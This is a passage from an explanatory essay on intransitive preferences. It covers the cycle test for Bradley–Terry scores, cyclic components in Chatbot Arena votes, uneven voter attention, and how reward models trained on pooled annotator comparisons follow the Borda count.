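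Birnbaum therefore recommends analysing the pattern of choices within each round. He also presents each pair twice per round to estimate how often people make mistakes. If a person has a fixed preference within a round and errs independently with probability e, her two choices differ with probability 2e(1 − e), so a reversal rate of 18% implies an error rate of 10%. Tversky's surviving data give only the overall rates, which aren't enough for this analysis. In his own experiments, Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices fitted any lexicographic semiorder.

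### Cycles in a minority of people

The most recent reanalysis reaches a different conclusion from Regenwetter's for some of the same people. Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Violations of transitive preference*, studied 116 participants from Tversky's experiment and four replications. They used a simple version of Tversky's rule of adding up advantages, in which the log-odds of choosing the larger prize depend only on how many steps apart the gambles are in the table. For Student 1, the best fit is

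log-odds = 2.52 − 0.98 × (number of steps).

This predicts that he will choose the larger prize 82%, 64%, 40% and 20% of the time for gambles one, two, three and four steps apart. His actual rates averaged 81%, 65%, 42.5% and 15%.

Without the constant 2.52, equally spaced Bradley–Terry scores would reproduce the log-odds exactly, so the constant is the part that no scores can represent. Summing the log-odds around any three gambles, in order of prize and back to the first, gives 2.52. The same loop through all five gives three times as much, 7.56, close to the observed 7.7.

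Ranyard and colleagues compared models by their Bayes factor, which measures how much better one model predicts the data than another. For Student 1, their model did about 14,000 times better than mixtures of transitive orders. Some of this advantage comes from the model having only two parameters and a form suited to the cycles Tversky was looking for. But even a model that allowed any choice rates did about ten times better than the mixtures. Regenwetter's test had shown only that Student 1's choices were compatible with changing transitive preferences, but those choices are much more likely if his preferences were cyclic.

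In this analysis, there is strong evidence against both weak stochastic transitivity and mixtures of transitive orders for three of the eight students, including Student 1. Three others have majority cycles that could arise from transitive preferences that change. The remaining two show no sign of intransitivity.

Ranyard and colleagues report that earlier Bayesian analyses of the four replications found strong evidence against mixtures of transitive orders for about a quarter of the participants. The proportion in the general population may well be lower, because all four studies used gambles that Tversky had designed to produce cycles, and one screened its participants as he did.

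Birnbaum's example doesn't undermine this finding, because it concerns people who satisfy the triangle inequality, and these people seem to violate it. Mistakes are a more serious concern, because a person with one fixed order of preference can violate the inequality if she errs more often on one pair than on the other two combined. Mistakes alone can't explain the choices of Student 1, who would have had to choose wrongly between the $5.00 and $4.00 gambles 85% of the time, but mistakes combined with changing preferences might.

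## Votes between chatbots and the test for a single score

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed language models and vote for the better one. Its operators turn the votes into one score per model and publish a ranking. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) cites a count of more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models, an average of over 26,000 per model.

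Arena's scores look like chess players' Elo ratings because they are Bradley–Terry scores rescaled to Elo's range, as *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) points out. Elo's method gives recent games more weight, while Arena assumes that models don't change and weights all votes equally. On the Elo scale, a lead of 100 points means a win rate of 64%, and 400 points means odds of 10 to 1.

A statistician can fit Bradley–Terry scores to almost any large collection of votes, just as she can fit a straight line to points that lie on a curve. The fitted scores may not reproduce the win rates, but whether they do can be determined exactly.

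### The cycle test

Let ℓ(A, B) be the log-odds that A beats B, so that ℓ(B, A) = −ℓ(A, B). In a graph of the comparisons, each model is a point, and a line joins any two models that voters have compared. If the graph is connected and no win rate is 0 or 1, Bradley–Terry scores that reproduce every win rate exist if and only if the cycle sum is zero around every closed loop.

Xing (2026) gives a short proof in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*. If scores exist, the cycle sum for models A, B and C is

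(u(A) − u(B)) + (u(B) − u(C)) + (u(C) − u(A)) = 0,

and the scores cancel in the same way around any longer loop. For the converse, suppose that all cycle sums are zero. We can then build the scores:

1. Choose one model as a reference and give it a score of 0.
2. For every other model, choose a path along the lines to the reference. Its score is the sum of the log-odds along that path.
3. The choice of path doesn't matter. If two paths from the same model had different sums, going to the reference along one and back along the other would give a closed route with a non-zero sum. Every closed route consists of simple loops, and perhaps some lines that it follows once in each direction, which cancel. So at least one loop would have a non-zero sum, contrary to our assumption.
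4. The scores reproduce every win rate. If voters have compared A with B, one path from A goes first to B and then follows B's path to the reference. So u(A) = ℓ(A, B) + u(B), and the difference between the scores equals the log-odds.

The marginal utilities of several goods had to meet the same kind of condition: the total gain could not depend on the route. *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008) compares this condition to the absence of arbitrage in a currency market. If every pair of currencies trades, a single price for each currency can explain all the exchange rates if and only if nobody can profit by exchanging money through three currencies and back to the first. For votes, the product of the odds around each loop must be 1.

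When voters have compared every pair of models, checking the triangles is enough, because any longer loop is a combination of them. When some pairs are missing, checking the triangles may not be enough. For example, if voters have compared four models only in a ring, there are no triangles to check, but the four log-odds around the ring may still have a non-zero sum.

### A cycle and a clear order

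Suppose A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two-thirds of the time. The odds are 2 to 1 in every case, so the cycle sum is 3 ln 2, or about 2.08, and no scores can reproduce these rates.

Maximum likelihood, the usual method of fitting Bradley–Terry scores, makes each model's predicted number of wins match its actual number. If voters compare all three pairs equally often, each model wins half its comparisons, so the fitted scores are all equal. The leaderboard would show a three-way tie, although no two of these models are evenly matched.

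Now suppose that A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and A beats C 90% of the time. The order is clear, but the cycle sum is

ln 1.5 + ln 1.5 − ln 9 ≈ −1.39,

so Bradley–Terry scores don't exist here either. The first two rates imply that A should beat C only 69% of the time. A least-squares fit to the log-odds spreads the discrepancy evenly, changing each of them by 0.46, and gives rates of 0.70, 0.70 and 0.85. Maximum likelihood gives 0.68, 0.68 and 0.82.

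Another link function fits the second table exactly. Give A, B and C scores of 2, 1 and 0, and let the better model win with probability

F(t) = 0.5 + 0.1t²

when its lead is t, for leads up to 2. A lead of 1 then gives 60%, and a lead of 2 gives 90%. Under this curve, voters hardly notice small differences in quality but notice large ones easily. The cycle test works for any strictly increasing link if we replace the log-odds by the lead that the link assigns to each win rate. Here the leads are 1, 1 and 2, and 1 + 1 − 2 = 0.

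I chose F after seeing the rates, so the perfect fit isn't evidence that voters behave this way. Data can contradict a link only if we fix the link in advance or require it to fit many pairs at once. *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models* (Makur and Singh, 2025) provides a way to test whether chance could explain the distance between the observed win rates and the best fit under a given link. If voters compare every pair of n models k times, the smallest misfit that such a test can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√(nk). Detecting a misfit half as large therefore takes four times as many votes per pair.

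### Between an order and an exact fit

The weak and strong forms of stochastic transitivity lie between an order and Bradley–Terry scores. If there are no exact ties, the weak form is enough to rank the models so that each one beats every model below it. If A beats B and B beats C, the strong form also requires A's win rate against C to be at least the larger of A's rate against B and B's rate against C.

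| A over B | B over C | A over C | Cycle sum | What can represent the rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2.08 | Neither an order nor scores |
| 60% | 60% | 55% | 0.61 | An order, but no scores under any link |
| 60% | 60% | 90% | −1.39 | Scores under some links |
| 60% | 60% | 69.2% | 0 | Bradley–Terry scores |

The second row satisfies the weak condition but not the strong one. For three models, a suitable link exists whenever all three rates are above one half and A's rate against C is strictly the largest.

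With four or more options, even strong stochastic transitivity doesn't guarantee a suitable link. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) gives an example with four cars. Buyers prefer car 1 to car 2 with probability 6/8, and car 3 to car 4 with probability 5/8. Under any link, car 1's score must then exceed car 2's by more than car 3's exceeds car 4's. Adding the difference between the scores of cars 2 and 3 to both sides shows that car 1's score must exceed car 3's by more than car 2's exceeds car 4's. But buyers prefer car 1 to car 3 with probability only 7/8, and always prefer car 2 to car 4, so no link fits these probabilities.

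The buyers always take the car that goes at least 10 kilometres further on a litre of fuel. If neither car does, they usually take the more comfortable one. The four cars go 20, 18, 12 and 6 kilometres per litre, so fuel economy determines the choice between cars 2 and 4 but not between cars 1 and 3. This rule resembles Tversky's lexicographic semiorder, but the majorities don't form a cycle because the more comfortable cars are also the more economical ones.

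Shah and colleagues prove that some tables with strong stochastic transitivity remain far from every link-based model, however many options there are. They also cite a 1997 study in which Ballinger and Wilcox rejected every link function they tried but found that strong stochastic transitivity usually held. A statistician who assumes only the strong condition can, in principle, estimate win rates nearly as accurately as one who assumes a particular link. If she assumes only the weak condition, her worst-case error is almost as large as with no assumption.

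### The score part and the cyclic component

When the cycle test fails, we can still ask how much of the voting pattern the scores explain. Jiang and colleagues answered this with a method now called HodgeRank, after the mathematician W. V. D. Hodge. It divides the log-odds into two parts:

ℓ(A, B) = (s(A) − s(B)) + c(A, B).

The scores s are the least-squares fit, weighted by the number of votes for each pair, and c is the cyclic component. If voters compare every pair equally often, a model's score is the sum of its log-odds against the others, divided by the number of models. In the example with rates of 60%, 60% and 90%, A's score is (0.41 + 2.20)/3 = 0.87, B's is 0 and C's is −0.87. The cyclic component is −0.46 on each of the steps from A to B, B to C and C to A.

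The two parts are perpendicular, so their sums of squared log-odds add up to the total, as in Pythagoras's theorem. The cyclic part makes up 12% of that total in this example and 100% in the example with rates of 2/3. For any single model, the weighted cyclic terms against all its opponents sum to zero. Its unexpected strength against some opponents exactly offsets its unexpected weakness against others, so changing its score can't improve the fit.

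Jiang and colleagues describe the size of the cyclic component as a "certificate of reliability" for the ranking. They also divide it further, into cycles that come from triangles and cycles that appear only in longer loops. If nearly all the inconsistency comes from triangles, they suggest, the ranking may be reliable for models that are far apart but not for close neighbours. Their illustration is a group of gourmets who can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizza, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but who nearly all prefer the second group to the first. (Some models of preference, such as the one in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026), keep the cyclic component instead of discarding it.)

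A large cyclic component also makes the scores depend on which models are in the competition. Suppose an exact copy of C joins the three models with win rates of 2/3. B now usually beats two opponents, and A usually loses to two. If voters compare all pairs equally often, B's Bradley–Terry score rises about 58 Elo points above A's, even though A still beats B two-thirds of the time. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) warns that developers could manipulate Elo ratings by adding clones. If Bradley–Terry scores reproduced all the win rates exactly, adding a copy would not change the gaps between the other models' scores.

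### Uneven attention

Xing proposes an explanation for cycles that doesn't require anyone to have cyclic preferences. Suppose a voter compares two fluent answers to a medical question, one of which contains a dangerous error. The difference in quality is large, but she may miss it and choose almost at random. Someone who sees only an even split in the votes can't tell this comparison from one between two equally good answers. Xing calls the first kind of comparison "hard because hidden" and the second "hard because close".

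In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing one answer over another are

η + β·Δ.

Here Δ is the difference in value that the voter would find if she considered everything relevant, β measures how much attention she gives the comparison, and η is a default tendency, such as a habit of choosing the answer on the left. This comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people weigh the benefit of a better choice against the cost of acquiring information. If each unit of information costs κ, then for given evidence the best policy sets the log-odds to the payoff difference divided by κ, plus a default. So β = 1/κ, and a costlier comparison gets less attention. Xing presents the formula as a simplified model and doesn't claim to derive it for overall vote shares, which average over many states of the evidence.

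If every comparison gets the same attention and there are no defaults, Bradley–Terry scores exist and are proportional to the true values. Scores can also exist when defaults distort them. For instance, if voters give every concise answer the same bonus, a concise answer's fitted score is β times its true value, plus the bonus. The votes still pass the cycle test, even though the scores partly measure brevity. When attention differs from pair to pair, the cycle sums are usually not zero.

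The fitted ranking can then be wrong even if every majority is right. In Xing's example, the true values of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Voters easily see that B is better than C, but they have trouble seeing that A is better than either. With attention of 0.4 for A and B, 0.2 for A and C, and 2 for B and C, the log-odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2.

| Pair | Actual win rate | Rate under the best Bradley–Terry scores |
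|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 88% | 75% |

The best-fitting scores are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. B comes first because Bradley–Terry scores rank models by total wins when voters compare all pairs equally often. With 100 votes on each pair, A wins 120 times and B wins 128 times. Most of B's wins are against C, because B is obviously better than C.

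This reversal doesn't depend on attention. *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive* (Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel, 2022) had already described it for games. In its example, the best player beats both of the others with probability γ, and the second-best beats the third with probability δ. The second-best player wins the most games on average, and so gets the highest score, when δ is greater than 3γ − 1. If γ is 60%, δ has to exceed 80%. Xing adds a reason why human voters might produce such rates.

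More votes of the same kind don't solve the problem, because they determine η + β·Δ but not its parts. In the example, true values of 100, 1 and 0 would fit the votes just as well as 2, 1 and 0 if attention were different. If defaults can vary freely from pair to pair, any values will fit, including ones that put C first.

Low attention also makes each vote less informative. Xing proves that the number of votes needed to tell which of two answers is better grows in proportion to 1/(βΔ)² when βΔ is small. To be right 95% of the time about a difference of 1, a researcher needs at least 4 votes if attention is 1 and at least 325 if it is 0.1, even if she knows how attentive the voters are.

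There is some direct evidence that β varies between people. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 participants made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters knew the true difference in each trial, so Xing could calculate how much a given difference changed the log-odds for each participant. This effect ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. Differences in eyesight or effort may explain the range as well as differences in attention do.

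The same experiment suggests that response times could supplement votes. Participants took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close to the target and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.0001 bits of information about the size of the difference, whereas the response time carried 0.035 bits. However, participants could see everything relevant to the choice, and comparisons were hard only because the bars were similarly close to the target. A voter who misses a dangerous error may answer as quickly as one who sees an obvious winner. If so, quick but evenly split votes would be a sign of a hidden difference, but the experiment doesn't test this.

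### Cycles in Arena's votes

Xing looked for a cyclic component in a public set of 57,477 Arena comparisons between 64 models. He dropped the ties, which made up 31% of the data, kept only pairs with at least 100 remaining votes, and took the largest connected group. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes. Giving each model a single score allows only 31 free differences to fit the 74 log-odds, which leaves 43 independent cycle sums to check.

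The cyclic component made up 4.2% of the total squared log-odds. But chance alone produces some inconsistency, because nobody observes the true win rates. To measure this, Xing fitted Bradley–Terry scores, used them to simulate the votes 2,000 times, and calculated the cyclic share each time. The share averaged 2.5% and was below 3.5% in 95% of the simulations. Only 0.8% of simulations would be expected to reach the observed 4.2%. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares the Bradley–Terry fit with a separate win rate for every pair, gave almost the same result (p = 0.007).

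Xing also predicts how much accuracy the fitted scores lose by leaving out the cyclic component. If a pair's true log-odds differ from the fitted ones by c, and both log-odds are small, the loss is about c²/8 nats per vote. Averaged over all the votes, this "one-eighth law" predicts a loss of 0.0038 bits per vote, about 10% more than the actual loss of 0.0034 bits. That is quite accurate, given that the law assumes small log-odds and some were as large as 1.8.

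More than half of this loss is sampling noise. Xing's rough estimate of the remainder is 0.0013 bits per vote. By the one-eighth law, this corresponds to a typical cyclic term of about 0.085, or about 15 Elo points, which is enough to turn a 50% win rate into 52%. The example with win rates of 2/3 loses 0.082 bits per vote, over 60 times Xing's estimate. Arena users can safely ignore cycles of this size when comparing a model near the top with one near the bottom, but the cycles could matter for two models only a few points apart.

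### How strong the evidence is

Xing's conclusion that the data reject "every scalar score" is broader than the test supports, because the test's log-odds assume the logistic link. The rates of 60%, 60% and 90% would fail the same test with enough votes, but scores of 2, 1 and 0 reproduce them under another link. The analysis also does not show that any majorities form a cycle. The most inconsistent triangle had a cycle sum about three standard errors from zero, which is unremarkable among so many triangles. A single order of the 32 models might still match every true majority.

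The result also depends on how ties are counted. It holds when the minimum number of votes per pair is 50 (p = 0.046) or 200 (p = 0.008). But if each tie counts as half a win for both models, p rises to 0.06 for the same pairs, and the effect is no longer significant when pairs with few votes are included. Xing suggests that ties dilute the signal because they carry little information. That may be true, but voters who miss a hidden difference are especially likely to declare a tie, so the excluded votes are among the most relevant to his explanation.

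Another problem is that the simulations treat all votes as independent. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that Arena's data don't identify voters and that one person may have voted many times. If a few enthusiasts cast many of the votes on certain pairs, the win rates for those pairs would be noisier than in Xing's simulations. If the variance were only about 20% larger than for independent votes, the likelihood-ratio result would no longer be significant at the 5% level.

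Even if the cyclic component is real, pooling different prompts could have caused it. Suppose half of all prompts are so easy that all models do equally well. On the other half, Bradley–Terry scores of 4, 2 and 0 for A, B and C predict the votes perfectly. A beats B on 88% of the hard prompts and 50% of the easy ones, or 69% overall. B beats C at the same rate, and A beats C 74% of the time. The cycle sum for the pooled rates is about 0.55. Bradley–Terry scores fit each kind of prompt exactly, and neither kind reverses the order of the models, but no scores fit the mixture exactly, because averaging win rates is not the same as averaging log-odds.

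If the ranking of the models changes with the prompt, pooling the votes can produce a majority cycle, as it did for the professor's three meeting places. This would happen if the ranking was A, B, C for programming, B, C, A for letters and C, A, B for mathematics. Disagreement between voters can also produce a cycle.

Xing acknowledges that his result doesn't distinguish uneven attention from pooling. Since Arena's data record the language, time and type of task for each vote, a researcher could repeat the analysis within each category. If the cyclic component disappeared even though enough votes remained to detect it, pooling would be the more likely explanation.

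### Scoring chatbots and scoring responses

Sun and colleagues distinguish two uses of the Bradley–Terry model. On a leaderboard, each chatbot is a player, and developers use many comparisons to estimate scores for a limited number of players. In reward modelling, each combination of a prompt and a response is a player. There are usually only about half as many comparisons as players, because annotators typically compare each response with just one other.

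That is too few to estimate a separate score for every response, so developers use one network to score them all. Sun and colleagues prove that, if the true reward is a smooth enough function of numerical features of the text, a neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry formula will predict preferences accurately given enough data.

The cycle test is therefore almost useless for ordinary reward-model data. If annotators compare two responses to each prompt, the graph for that prompt is a single line with no loops. A test would need at least three responses to the same prompt, with many votes on every pair. If the responses are closely matched, each pair would need about 190 votes for a cycle sum of 0.5 to be twice its standard error.

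We also can't infer from Arena's votes that a single score per response is impossible. A chatbot's win rate is an average over many prompts and responses, and the example with easy and hard prompts shows that such averages can fail the cycle test even when every individual comparison fits Bradley–Terry scores exactly. Conversely, cycles among individual responses could cancel out in the average and leave the chatbots with consistent scores.

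Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly to pick the best one, so it doesn't need to predict choice rates. They propose training an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response will win its comparison, and using the classifier's output as the reward. They compared this method with Bradley–Terry training in more than 12,000 experimental runs, using six language models and two datasets, and found it a workable alternative.

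Their argument assumes that annotators are more likely to choose correctly when the difference in true reward is larger. Uneven attention violates this assumption. In Xing's example, voters choose correctly 88% of the time between B and C, whose values differ by 1, but only 60% of the time between A and C, whose values differ by 2. The classifier would make the same mistake as the Bradley–Terry model. If annotators compared all three pairs equally often, it would learn that B wins 64% of its comparisons and A wins 60%, so it would give B the higher reward.

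## Reward models trained on the comparisons of many annotators

Developers pool the comparisons of many annotators and train one reward model on all of them, usually without information about who made each comparison. Even if each annotator's preferences fit a utility function, there may be no single score that fits the pooled comparisons.

### Consistent people with inconsistent totals

Suppose three annotators rank the responses A, B and C in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB, from best to worst. Utilities of 2, 1 and 0 represent each annotator's ranking, but majorities of two to one prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. No single set of scores can reproduce this Condorcet cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described the problem for elections in the 1780s.

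Random errors don't remove the cycle. If each of the three annotators follows the Bradley–Terry model with scores of 4, 2 and 0 for her first, second and third choices, two of them choose A over B 88% of the time and the third does so 2% of the time, for an average of 59%. B beats C and C beats A at the same rate.

Bradley–Terry scores can fail to exist even when annotators disagree much less. Both annotators in this table think A is at least as good as B, and B at least as good as C.

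| | Scores for A, B, C | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | 2, 0, 0 | 88% | 50% | 88% |
| Annotator 2 | 2, 2, 0 | 50% | 88% | 88% |
| Pooled | None | 69% | 69% | 88% |

The pooled log-odds are about 0.80, 0.80 and 2, so the cycle sum is 0.80 + 0.80 − 2 = −0.40. The pooled comparisons fail the test even though each annotator's comparisons pass it, because the logistic curve flattens as the gap between two scores grows. On average the annotators put A ahead of B by 1, which would give a rate of 73%, but the average of their actual rates, 88% and 50%, is only 69%. In this example, pooling makes a gap look smaller when the annotators disagree about its size. They agree about the gap between A and C, so pooling leaves that rate unchanged.

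The error here is small. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores predict rates of 71%, 71% and 86%, and scores of 2, 1 and 0 fit the pooled rates exactly under a different link function.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a comparison but is not an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is one example, and the criterion she applied is another. One of Anthropic's datasets, for instance, contains both comparisons of how helpful responses are and comparisons of how harmless they are. A single annotator whose criterion changes can therefore produce the same inconsistencies as a group, just as the professor's preferred meeting place depended on where she was teaching.

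### What the fitted score measures

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted scores rank responses by their Borda count, the average rate at which a response beats the others. The theorem assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model that can assign any score to each response. Jean-Charles de Borda proposed the corresponding voting rule in the eighteenth century.

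The reason is that, as on a chatbot leaderboard, the best fit makes each response's predicted average win rate equal its actual one, and a higher score means a higher predicted average. This is also why B came first in Xing's example of uneven attention, although A won a majority in both of its pairings. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equality of predicted and actual averages back to Zermelo.

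*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank red first, green second and blue last. The other three rank blue first, red second and green last. Of the 15 pairwise comparisons, red wins 7, blue wins 6 and green wins 2, so red gets the highest reward, although three of the five people like blue best. The Bradley–Terry scores are about 1.55 for red, 1.24 for blue and 0 for green. They predict that red beats blue 58% of the time, but it does so 40% of the time.

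Red may be the better choice, although *Jackpot!* calls this outcome counterintuitive. If everyone's utilities for their first, second and third choices are 2, 1 and 0, red has an average utility of 1.4 and blue has 1.2. If they are 10, 1 and 0, blue has 6 and red has 4.6. The comparisons are the same in both cases. Halpern and colleagues explain that the Borda count favours a response that most people find acceptable over one that some people love and others dislike.

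The influence of green, which nobody ranks first, is harder to defend. If annotators compared only red and blue, blue would win by three to two. Halpern and colleagues state the Borda result for responses sampled at different rates, where a response's Borda count is its win rate against a randomly sampled opponent. If the developer samples green less than half as often as each of the other two colours, blue gets the highest reward, so the winner depends on sampling rates that don't reflect what people prefer.

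Language models often produce many paraphrases of the same answer, so a developer's sample may contain one answer far more often than another. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia and co-workers that weights each response by the share of the response space closer to it than to any other sampled response. Near-duplicates then split a weight, so adding another barely changes the rewards. The developer still has to choose how to measure the distance between responses.

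Siththaranjan and colleagues also point out that annotators can gain by misreporting their preferences. If the three people who like blue best claimed to prefer green to red, blue would still have 6 wins, but green would have 5 and red 4, so blue would get the highest reward.

### Mild majorities and large losses

To show how the Borda count can differ from average utility, Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, but a few need the information badly. The developers train the chatbot on everyone's comparisons, and it learns to leave the grant out.

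Suppose that leaving the grant out raises the utility of the 80% of students with high incomes by 1 and lowers the utility of the other 20% by 10. The average change is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2, so the developers should include the grant if they care about average utility. If the students follow the Bradley–Terry model, 73% of the richer students and almost none of the poorer ones choose the response without the grant. Overall, 58% of students choose it, so it gets a reward about 0.34 higher than the response with the grant.

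If every student had a mild preference of 0.34 for the response without the grant, the comparisons would look the same, and leaving the grant out would be right. More comparisons of this kind can't distinguish the two populations. Halpern and colleagues explain that this ambiguity arises under every nonlinear link function. Under a linear link, the average choice rate depends only on the average difference in utility, so the Borda count would rank responses by average utility. But a linear link can hold only for a limited range of utility differences, because probabilities must lie between 0 and 1.

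Gölz and co-workers, whose results Halpern and colleagues survey, worked out how much this can reduce average utility. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each annotator's log-odds of preferring one response to another are η times the difference between her utilities for them. In the worst case, when η is large, the best response has at least about η times the average utility of the response with the highest reward, and at most a constant times η² as much. Much of this loss is due to the data, because any rule that uses only one comparison per annotator can lose a factor of about η/2.

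A second comparison from each annotator can help. Suppose the developers ask each student the same question twice, and her errors are independent. In the divided population, 26% of students would choose the response with the grant both times, because almost all the poorer students would do so. In the population with a uniform mild preference, only 17% would. Halpern and colleagues cite proofs that, under certain conditions on the form of people's preferences, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover how preferences vary across the population. The developers could then maximise average utility, or give more weight to those who lose most.

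### Condorcet cycles as responses multiply

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, claim that a reward model can represent people's pooled preferences if and only if those preferences contain no Condorcet cycle. By their definition, a reward model represents the preferences if, for every pair of responses, it gives the higher score to the one the majority prefers. It does not have to reproduce the size of the majority.

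With this definition, the equivalence applies a standard result to majority preferences: an ordinal utility function on a finite set exists exactly when the preference is complete and transitive. Liu and colleagues assume that there are no ties, so the majority preference is complete, and it is transitive exactly when it has no cycles. From the same assumption, they also show that every set of responses with a cycle contains a cycle of three.

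A reward model in this sense may be of little use to a developer who trains with the Bradley–Terry formula. Such a model exists for the two annotators with pooled rates of 69%, 69% and 88%, although no Bradley–Terry scores fit those rates. One also exists for the five people choosing colours, because their majorities rank blue first, red second and green third, but Bradley–Terry training puts red first.

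Liu and colleagues then ask how likely a cycle is. For three responses, they drew the shares of people holding each of the six possible rankings at random, and about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. For larger numbers of responses, they assume that at least three annotators each pick a complete ranking independently and that every ranking is equally likely. The probability of at least one cycle among n responses is then at least

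1 − c₁·exp(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. It approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows.

A simple argument gives this rate for three annotators. Three random rankings of three responses produce a majority cycle with probability 12/216, or 1/18. If we divide the n responses into separate groups of three, the rankings within different groups are independent, so the probability that no group contains a cycle is 17/18 to the power of the number of groups. The chance of a cycle is therefore at least about 52% with 40 responses and at least about 85% with 100. The true probabilities are higher because this argument ignores cycles that involve responses from different groups.

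Assuming that all rankings are equally likely is unrealistic, because it implies that no response is better than any other. Liu and colleagues therefore prove the same result for the Luce model. In this model, each response has a positive weight, and an annotator ranks the responses from the top down, choosing each one from those remaining with probability proportional to its weight. The weights can differ, but they must all lie between two positive limits that don't depend on the number of responses. As that number grows, more responses must therefore have nearly equal weights, which makes cycles among them likely.

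This theorem concerns a growing number of responses with the number of annotators fixed, although *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) cites it as a result about a growing pool of annotators. Adding annotators can instead make a cycle less likely. If the responses in a fixed set all have different weights in the Luce model, the majority preferences of a large enough group will almost certainly follow those weights, so the probability of a cycle goes to zero as the group grows. If all rankings are equally likely, the probability for three responses approaches about 8.8%.

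Liu and colleagues conclude that models trained by RLHF will fail to represent human preferences effectively. I think this is too strong. A hundred responses contain 161,700 groups of three, and by their definition a single cyclic group rules out a reward model, even though a score could still agree with the majority on nearly all pairs. Cycles also don't matter much if they occur only among poor responses. In one of their examples, three responses form a cycle and a fourth beats them all, so there is a clear best response.

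Such a winner becomes rarer as the number of responses, n, grows, but more slowly. For three annotators under the same assumptions, the probability that some response beats every other falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, so quadrupling the number of responses would only about halve it.

### Disagreement and finer representations

In the results so far, each response is a separate item with its own score. A reward model instead converts a prompt and a response into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and computes the score from that list. Two responses with the same embedding must get the same score. Dong and colleagues study how the choice of embedding affects the fit.

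They begin with the excess loss, which measures how much worse the reward model predicts comparisons than a model that knew every pooled rate. They prove that it is the sum of two parts:

- The embedding loss is the cost of treating responses with the same embedding as interchangeable.
- The agreement cost is the cost of the scores failing to match the rates that remain after this averaging.

Their example has three responses in a cycle, each beating the next two-thirds of the time. An embedding that gives all three different values has no embedding loss. But the best scores are equal, so the model predicts 50% for every pair. The total loss is 0.082 bits per comparison, as in the example with three chatbots, and all of it is agreement cost. If the embedding can't distinguish the first response from the third, the second response beats the merged pair half the time, because it beats one of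 them two-thirds of the time and the other one-third of the time. Equal scores match that rate exactly, so the agreement cost is zero. The embedding loss is now 0.082 bits.

Dong and colleagues also show that if the model's predictions are no more extreme than the rates visible through the embedding, the agreement cost is at least 1/18 of a weighted average of the squared cycle sums of all triples. In the three-response example, this lower bound is about a third of the true cost. As the embedding becomes more detailed, the embedding loss falls or stays the same, and more cycles can become visible.

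Dong and colleagues tested the idea on three datasets with two pretrained text encoders. Jester contains people's ratings of jokes, which the researchers turned into pairwise comparisons. Sushi contains rankings of types of sushi, and MT-Bench contains human judgments of chatbot dialogues. On all three, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose as the number of dimensions increased. The total was often lowest at an intermediate number, and the researchers conclude that the richest representation may not be the best.

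This conclusion doesn't follow from the split. Dong and colleagues assume that each larger embedding preserves every distinction that the smaller ones make. A model can then compute from a larger embedding any score it could compute from a smaller one, so the lowest achievable total can't rise as dimensions are added. In the three-response example, that minimum is 0.082 bits for both embeddings. If the measured total rises, the cause must be something else, such as incomplete training, sampling error or embeddings that don't meet the assumption. A detailed model can also overfit a small dataset, but that would happen even if all annotators agreed.

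The split still helps show where the loss comes from. On Jester and Sushi, each person's ratings or rankings are transitive, so any inconsistency in the true pooled rates comes from combining different people. A better encoder can't remove this disagreement, though it can reveal it.

### One annotator per pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, ask why RLHF works well in practice if it follows the Borda count, which can overrule a majority. They test it against four conditions, which researchers in social choice theory, the study of collective decisions, use to judge voting rules:

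- Pareto optimality: if everyone prefers one response to another, it gets the higher score.
- Majority consistency: a response that more than half of the annotators rank first gets the highest score.
- Condorcet consistency: a response that beats every other by a majority gets the highest score.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majorities form a complete ranking, the scores follow it.

With red in first place, the colour example violates all of these except Pareto optimality.

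Xiao and colleagues attribute this to developers usually paying only one annotator to judge each pair. If every pair of responses has exactly one label, each win rate is 0 or 1, and the Borda count is the number of wins. A response that wins all its comparisons has the most wins, and if the labels form a complete ranking, ordering the responses by wins gives the same ranking. Reward learning then satisfies Condorcet consistency and pairwise majority consistency.

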